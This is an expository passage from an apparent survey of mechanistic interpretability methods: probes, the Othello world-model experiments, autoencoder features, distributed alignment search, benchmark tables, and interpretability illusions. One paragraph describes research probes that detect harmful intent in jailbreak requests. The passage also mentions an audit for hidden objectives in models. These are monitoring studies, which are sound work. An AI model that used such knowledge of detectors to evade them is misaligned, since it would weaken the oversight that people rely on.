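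High accuracy shows that the probe can decode the concept, but the model may not use it. In the two-neuron space, concept A lies along (0.6, 0.8) and B along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose everything after this layer depends only on B. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) would recover A perfectly, yet changing A would not change the output. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, so a careful researcher also trains a probe on an untrained copy of the model and compares the two probes' accuracy.

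Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent the concept differently from how the researcher defined it. This happened in a series of experiments on the board game Othello.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they trained a model on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games could not explain the result.

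Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. The best non-linear probes got only 1.7% wrong, but on the untrained network non-linear probes did hardly better than linear ones. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

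Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, marking each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white in their tests.

Representing discs as "mine" or "yours" suits the model's task. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own. Suppose the model has a direction for a square whose value is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so the disc's colour can't be read from this direction alone. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining ownership with whose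 turn it is. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is about what it would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the others. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so that strategy would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

Both teams also edited the model's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until their non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues report that this method gave an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They got 0.10 simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer.

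The first intervention worked even though it targeted colour, the less natural concept. In any one position, changing a disc's colour also switches it between "mine" and "yours", so the two hypotheses predict the same new moves. Applying the same edit on both players' turns would separate them. If the model stored colour, the same direction would turn a disc black on every turn, but if it stores ownership, the direction that does this reverses each time the turn changes.

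The board representation does not explain everything the model does. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probe could read the whole board. Edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors, so the model probably uses it alongside some shortcut. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

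### Ordinary probes and autoencoder features

A researcher could also look for the concept among the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the features are the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses every neuron. Two teams tested this in 2025, and neither found the advantage it had hoped for.

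Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They also trained five ordinary classifiers directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They then chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then with feature probes included. If the probes are useful, including them should raise scores on test data. With plenty of clean data, they chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without the probes.

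They had expected features to help more when the data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels, but the average did not improve in any of these conditions. Feature probes also often did worse than logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs. One task was to detect whether a sentence mentioned a living room, and the team changed the language of the test sentences. The probe relied partly on a feature for living rooms and partly on one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight features raised its AUROC on the changed sentences by 0.024.

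Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous text to be repeated in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of this gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

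The features did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an autoencoder could also uncover such problems.

Readers disagreed about how much these results count against autoencoders. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the Kantamneni study, thought it was unfair to use one layer for every task, since a concept may match a few features at one layer but not at another. The criticism has some merit, because the team chose the layer where the ordinary classifiers did best.

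Sam Marks, who co-wrote the hidden-objectives audit described earlier, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might fail such a test. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. He would prefer a test in which people read the feature descriptions and decide which features the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a gap this large meant the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept, whether or not the model had one.

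Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A feature that captured the model's concept would match the labels less well than a probe trained on them, but might better predict which requests the model refuses. Neither study tested this. The evidence still clearly favours an ordinary probe for someone who has labelled examples and only wants a detector.

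### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, tests whether the model uses a concept in a particular way. The researcher first states a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, and the method then searches for a subspace that acts as one variable in those steps.

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, an algorithm with named variables. It must give a definite output for any input, including when someone fixes one of its variables at a different value.
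2. The researcher chooses one activation vector h, such as the residual stream at a certain layer and token.
3. A rotation matrix R gives new coordinates for the vector, z = Rh, and the researcher reserves a few of them for the variable X.
4. The researcher runs the network on a base input b and a counterfactual input c. In the base run, the reserved coordinates take the values they had on c, while the others keep their own values. The researcher rotates the vector back and lets the run finish.
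5. The causal model makes the matching calculation. It runs on b with X fixed at the value it has on c.
6. Training adjusts R, but not the network, until the two outputs agree as often as possible. The researcher then measures agreement on new pairs.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[H(b; X ← X(c)) = N(b; Π ← Π(c))]

The sum runs over all pairs (b, c) in the test set D. H is the causal model, N is the network, and Π stands for the reserved coordinates. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues call the property this formula measures counterfactual faithfulness.

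The two-neuron space shows why the rotation helps. Let the base input have A = 1 and B = 1, which gives neuron values of (1.4, 0.2), and let the counterfactual have A = 3 and B = 2, which gives (3.4, 1.2). Swapping only A should produce A = 3 and B = 1, which is (2.6, 1.8), so both neurons have to change to values they had on neither input. Swapping neuron 1 alone gives (3.4, 0.2), which raises A only to 2.2 and also raises B to 2.6. A search over rotations can find the direction that isolates A, which a search over individual neurons would miss.

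For example, suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. The base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47. In the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry variable is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. Putting this 0 into the base calculation leaves the last digit at 2 but makes the first digit 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the causal model predicts 32.

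If the network also answers 32 after the swap, the pair counts as a match. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap had no effect on the carry, and 77 would mean that it had brought over the whole sum. Because 32 is the wrong answer to 17 + 25, a match is much stronger evidence than a probe that can tell which sums involve a carry.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested such methods on their own tasks and with their own measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them on shared models, tasks and counterfactual inputs, with public leaderboards and a private test set. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables. The variables track covers these tasks:

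- In multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right answer in the list and the other is the letter the model should output. The questions come from two datasets, one about the colours of objects (MCQA) and one about school science (ARC Easy).
- In two-digit addition, the variable is the carry.
- In questions about cities, from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL, the variables are the city's country, continent and language.
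- In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the variables are the name that occurs twice and its position.

The counterfactuals separate variables that usually go together. Suppose the right answer is choice D in the base question, but in the counterfactual the right answer is the second choice and has a different letter. Swapping the position variable should make the model output the letter of the base question's second choice, while swapping the answer variable should make it output the counterfactual's letter. For cities, swapping the country variable should change the model's answer about a city's country but not its answer about the city's language. The benchmark uses only examples that the model answers correctly before any intervention.

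Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compared five methods. Distributed alignment search creates new directions to fit the hypothesis. Three others start from existing units and use the hypothesis only to learn which of them to swap. These units are neurons (coordinates of the residual stream, except in the task about names), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or features from public autoencoders. The fifth swaps the whole vector. Each cell in the table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

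| Task and variable | Model | Alignment search | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, answer | Gemma 2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| MCQA, answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| MCQA, answer | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | Not tested | 35 (99) |
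| MCQA, position | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, position | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, position | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | Not tested | 49 (99) |
| ARC Easy, answer | Gemma 2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC Easy, answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
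| ARC Easy, position | Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC Easy, position | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City, continent | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
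| City, continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City, country | Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City, country | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City, language | Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| City, language | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

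Alignment search had the highest average in 17 of the 18 rows. The task about names is scored instead by the squared error in predicting how strongly GPT-2 Small prefers one name to the other. Alignment search did best there too, with errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.22 and 2.35 for individual neurons of the attention heads' outputs.

This success is unsurprising, because only alignment search builds its units to maximise the score. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is more informative, because the same procedure selects from both. Features score lower on average than neurons in all 16 rows that include features. In the best layer, features beat neurons in three rows, each by one point. The autoencoders therefore did not help locate these variables.

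The best-layer scores also show why the average matters. Swapping the whole vector at the best layer changes the multiple-choice answer as predicted 99% or 100% of the time, even though, like the whole-layer swaps described earlier, it doesn't isolate any part of the vector. It does much worse on answer position in most models, and on cities, where some information has to change while the rest stays the same.

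The carry variable is the main exception. In Gemma 2, alignment search averaged 31%, slightly below the score for neurons, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues describe all the results for that model as no better than chance. Under the hypothesis, the answer should stay the same in about a quarter of the test pairs, so even an intervention with no effect would score about 25%. Llama 3.1 did better, with 65% in its best layer, but this is weak support for the hypothesis. One difference is that Llama 3.1 represents a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma 2 splits it into digits. The models may add numbers without a carry variable, or they may store one in a form that no linear subspace captures.

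### Non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop invited teams to improve on these results. Only one team entered the causal variables track, with two extensions of alignment search (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The "orthogonal" version passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The "nonlinear" version also mixes the coordinates with a small MLP during training.

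| Variable | Model | Alignment search | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City, country | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City, language | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| MCQA, answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | Not entered | 95 (100) |
| MCQA, position | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | Not entered | 81 (94) |
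| MCQA, answer | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| MCQA, position | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Addition, carry | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | Not entered |

The gains are large for cities, small for multiple-choice questions and absent for the carry. The team submitted no entry for Gemma 2, so the carry result for that model still stands. The simpler version did about as well as the version with the MLP, which suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on the MLP's extra flexibility.

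Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods increase the risk of learning the concept during training instead of finding it in the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports experiments in which differences between layers appeared with linear maps but disappeared with non-linear ones.

### Units made from a role and a filler

All these methods look for a variable in a fixed set of coordinates, but some information is harder to describe that way. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would give the same sum, so the model also needs a way to record which animal does the chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

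McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve it by multiplying vectors. Each element of a structure is a filler, such as "cats", and its place in the structure is a role, such as subject. Their formula for the activation vector is:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ is a table of every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second. W and b turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the right length. For a simple example, let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the first and second positions have the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then "CA" is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" is (1, 3). In a real network, W stretches and rotates the space, so the pattern is not visible in the neurons.

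To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles, then train the vectors, W and b to imitate a network's activations. They replace the activations with these imitations and check whether the network still gives the right output. They first tried this on four types of small network that they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When each role gave a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for every combination of network and task. Giving every letter the same role worked badly. Roles based on neighbouring letters also worked badly, despite having far more adjustable numbers, so flexibility alone does not explain the success of the position-based roles.

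They next examined seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They imitated the activation vector at the full stop after a sentence or list, then used a separately trained network to reconstruct the preceding text from the imitation. With suitable roles, the network reconstructed the text about as well from the imitations as from the original vectors. This shows that the vector at the full stop carries the structure, but not that the language model uses it.

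The strongest evidence comes from tests of GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for every token of the problem at every layer, changing nothing in the fixed text of the prompt. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The replacements needed roles specific to each task, and the vector at each token had to represent that token and the ones before it.

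They also edited parts of the structure. To move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, they subtracted one product and added another:

E′ = E − W(f_polite ⊗ r_object adjective) + W(f_polite ⊗ r_subject adjective)

After an edit to move the adjective, the model given "The economists stopped the polite tourists" behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives worked 98% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90%. Editing only the vector at the affected token was usually enough to replace one word or number with another, but not to change a word's role, so the model seems to spread information about structure across several tokens.

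These edits test the hypothesis differently from alignment search, which trains its subspace directly on the results of interventions. McCoy and colleagues trained their vectors only to match activations, so editing them was not guaranteed to change the output correctly.

A network might still store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated concepts, each with its own direction, as the features of an autoencoder would suggest. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairs of filler and role out of their imitation's training data. If each pair had an unrelated direction, the imitation could place the missing ones only by chance. With three missing pairs, for example, it would place them all correctly one time in six. It did clearly better than chance for almost all the networks and tasks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. Most of the networks therefore combine roles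 and fillers systematically, though they may also have separate directions for some pairs.

The method may not identify exactly which structure a model uses. The researcher has to propose the roles, and a richer set than the model needs can fit because it contains the right one. For example, roles that count from both ends of a list will fit a model that counts only from the left. Several other ways of binding vectors are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit does not show which one the model uses. The tests used short problems with a known structure, and the tests on GPT-OSS alone took more than 3,000 hours of processor time. McCoy and colleagues leave open how the network builds these products and how later layers read them.

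## Checking that a matched concept belongs to the model's own computation

Alignment search and the role-and-filler method both adjust a map until a network's activations fit a researcher's chosen concept. A close fit shows concept alignment but not faithfulness, which requires the network to compute with the concept. The more freely a method can search for a match, the less a match proves. Similarly, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten points with different x-values, so its fit is no evidence about what produced them, whereas a straight line is unlikely to pass through all ten by chance. Researchers turned to interventions partly because probes have this problem, but interventions that involve training have it too.

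### A direction that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with one input, three hidden neurons and one output. On input x, the hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is:

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network therefore returns x, which reaches the output only through neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. Neuron 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant.

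Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in values from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching neuron 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, and patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone leaves the output at 1. Surprisingly, patching the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, about (0.71, 0.71, 0), also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ along this direction because neuron 1 differs, but patching along it adds 2 to both neurons. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The effect is the same as patching the true variable, neuron 3, but it comes from neuron 2, which never changes on ordinary inputs.

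The activations in an MLP block can vary in many directions without affecting anything later in the model. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons after the nonlinearity, and its second matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers. The matrix therefore discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the task about two names. GPT-2 Small gets a prompt in which Mary and John went shopping and John then gave milk to someone, and it should name Mary, who is mentioned only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

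The team used alignment search to look for a direction that carries the position signal in that block, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

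| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| All the block's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, keeping only what three of the later heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
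| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The minus sign means that patching the whole MLP block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Patching one direction in the block nevertheless removed almost half of the model's confidence in that name, and most of this effect disappeared without the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The three-neuron network showed the same pattern. Searching subspaces of 100 dimensions instead of one gave a slightly stronger illusion, and the team found similar directions in MLP blocks when testing factual recall.

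The residual-stream direction passed the same test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 expected for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider it faithful, and recommend searching the residual stream because every signal at that position must pass through it.

### The dispute over the illusion

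According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes the reply as treating well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

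Patching alone cannot settle whether a direction belongs to the model's own computation. In the three-neuron network, patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises the output by 4, and patching along (0.71, −0.71, 0) lowers it by 4. One reading is that neurons 1 and 2 contain two real signals that cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading and show that rotating the axes of the hidden layer can give the supposedly illusory direction the role of neuron 3, so the distinction between illusory and real directions is artificial in this small network.

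They think cancellation is a poor explanation of the real case. A direction like theirs should exist in nearly any MLP block between two parts that exchange information through the residual stream, and all those blocks seem unlikely to take part in every such exchange. Strong signals also seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly very often. Changing the axes to make the MLP direction look natural would require mixing the block's activations with the residual stream, although heads and MLP blocks seem to do different jobs.

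While both sides can accept the measurements, they disagree about whether an account of how the network works should include a route that ordinary inputs don't use. The route does belong in an account of what an intervention could make the network do. But the MLP direction is a wrong explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John unless further evidence shows that the two signals exist and cancel.

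### Effects larger than the whole site

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose measuring the problem by comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation vector at the same place. Whole-vector patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed there. If the learned direction has a larger effect, they call the difference its excess.

It may seem impossible for a part to do more than the whole. For small changes, however, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything, and some of them can be negative. In the three-neuron network, the two directions above and neuron 3 contribute 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the correct change of 4. In general, the effect of patching along a direction d of length 1 is approximately:

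e(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

Δ is the difference between the two activation vectors, and w is the gradient of the output measure. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole vector has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole vector has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues described.

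A training objective that rewards larger effects will therefore select a halfway direction, whether or not that direction isolates the concept better. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and all the pairs share the same w up to scale, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole vector. Just before the output, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

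Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first examined the last activation vector before the output, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Alignment search with its usual cross-entropy loss produced a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 depending on the model. They then kept the starting directions and changed only the objective, to match the effect of changing the input instead of maximising the probability of the new answer. The learned effects were then a median of 3% from that target.

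In the six smallest models, patching a learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the words "I cherished it", patching the whole vector at "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the input, while patching the learned direction had 86%. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, and their median was 4% of the effect of changing the input.

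Much of the excess depends on changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the later attention weights at their unpatched values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while the same step removed about 10% of the total effect of whole-vector patching. A learned direction can make later positions attend to a word they otherwise would not.

Alignment search's lead in published rankings may reflect what its objective rewards more than an ability to find the right variable. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, its median score is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-vector patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's code mixed up token positions, which affected 19 tasks. On the other ten, alignment search beat whole-vector patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the competing methods did so in 76 of 600 cases.

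The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark mostly counts correct answers, which makes an excess harder to see. Once whole-vector patching gives the expected answer for every pair, a direction that pushes the model further cannot score higher. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that accuracy alone does not show whether the newer methods in the 2025 shared task beat alignment search by locating variables better or by adding more excess.

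An excess does not prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also exceeded its whole site, by 140.7% to 123.6%. The comparison shows how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but a researcher needs other evidence to decide whether the direction represents the variable.

### A map that can align any algorithm with any network

These problems arise even though the maps are linear. A theorem by Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows what happens without that limit. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there is an invertible map that makes the network match the algorithm perfectly, both on ordinary inputs and when a researcher swaps variables between inputs. The assumptions are:

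- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never give the same activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in every layer.
- The network already gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

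Most of these are easy to accept for language models. The team proves that the second almost always holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds the map layer by layer:

1. Since the inputs can be listed, so can the activation vectors they produce. The map gives each vector a new set of coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the vector. There are enough real numbers to do this.
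2. Any coordinate now contains all the information needed to work out any variable of the algorithm. The researcher can assign one coordinate to each variable, and the spare one preserves the information for later layers.
3. Swapping a coordinate between two runs usually creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any activation vector that is not already in use, so it uses one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

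For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the map assigns (5, 5) to the sum 17 + 25 and (8, 8) to 30 + 47. Swapping the first coordinate, which stands for the carry, gives (8, 5). The algorithm requires the answer 32, so the map translates (8, 5) into an activation vector that makes the network answer 32. If the algorithm required 99 instead, the map could use a vector that makes the network answer 99. The map acts as a table of answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each one.

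The theorem does not show that training would find such a map from a limited number of examples, so the team tested this. They used reversible networks as non-linear maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task about two names. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for untrained models of every size. With an eight-layer map, accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout the training of the largest model, which began to learn the task only at about step 3,000. In a small network for comparing pairs of objects, the most flexible map scored over 80% before the network was trained.

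The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these scores show that a nearly perfect match can appear even when there is no relevant computation to find. However, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that only copied the first object to a variable before comparing the pairs. The team suspects that its non-linear map was too small.

### Linear maps and generalisation

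One response is to allow only linear maps. They have fewer ways to store answers, and later parts of the network can easily use any information that a linear map can extract. In the Pythia experiments, the linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while the larger non-linear maps scored high from the start. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) add in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet shown that a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly.

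This is a reason to try linear maps first, but it does not prove that models store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations. Linear maps can also add something of their own, since their interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the studied network's own accuracy. If a search with a linear map fails, the variable may be absent or stored in a form that the map cannot capture.

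Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the definition of implementation broad and set a higher standard for explanations. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map makes the two respond alike to interventions, even if the map is extremely complicated, because such a map lets a researcher control the network. But they think an explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to fit the map. Philosophers had a similar debate about whether almost any physical system could count as running almost any program.

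In their example, someone sees two pairs of pictures and decides whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child works out "same or different" for each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, that would suggest the child represents something narrower, such as sameness of expression.

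The non-linear maps did badly on this kind of test, with low interchange accuracy when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. The map had apparently learned how to produce particular names without finding a general variable for their order. Linear maps have had some success. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

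Limiting the map makes accidental matches harder to find, whereas testing generalisation checks whether a match is useful on new inputs. The generalisation test is more relevant to claims about what a model will do after deployment, but researchers have to decide which changes to the inputs the explanation should hold under.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Simple maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR from simpler steps. For example:

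XOR(a, b) = (a or b) and not (a and b)

XOR(a, b) = (a and not b) or (b and not a)

These formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables, so a researcher might hope to find out which one a network follows by looking inside it.

Méloux and colleagues tried both main strategies. In the first, a researcher proposes an algorithm and searches for its variables in the network. They tested two candidate algorithms for XOR on every subset of neurons, with no rotation or non-linear map. Each algorithm achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in more than one place. In the second strategy, the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its neurons. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and a single circuit had several interpretations that were consistent with the neurons' activations at every step.

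Some of the alternatives may differ only in their labels. If a neuron is high when a or b is 1, a researcher can label its high state "or". They can also reverse the labels and call that state "neither", as long as they change the next step to match. Both versions would meet the definition of a consistent interpretation. But relabelling cannot account for all the alternatives, because different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different neurons, imply different causal routes from input to output. The networks were also tiny, and exhaustive tests of this kind are not possible in a language model.

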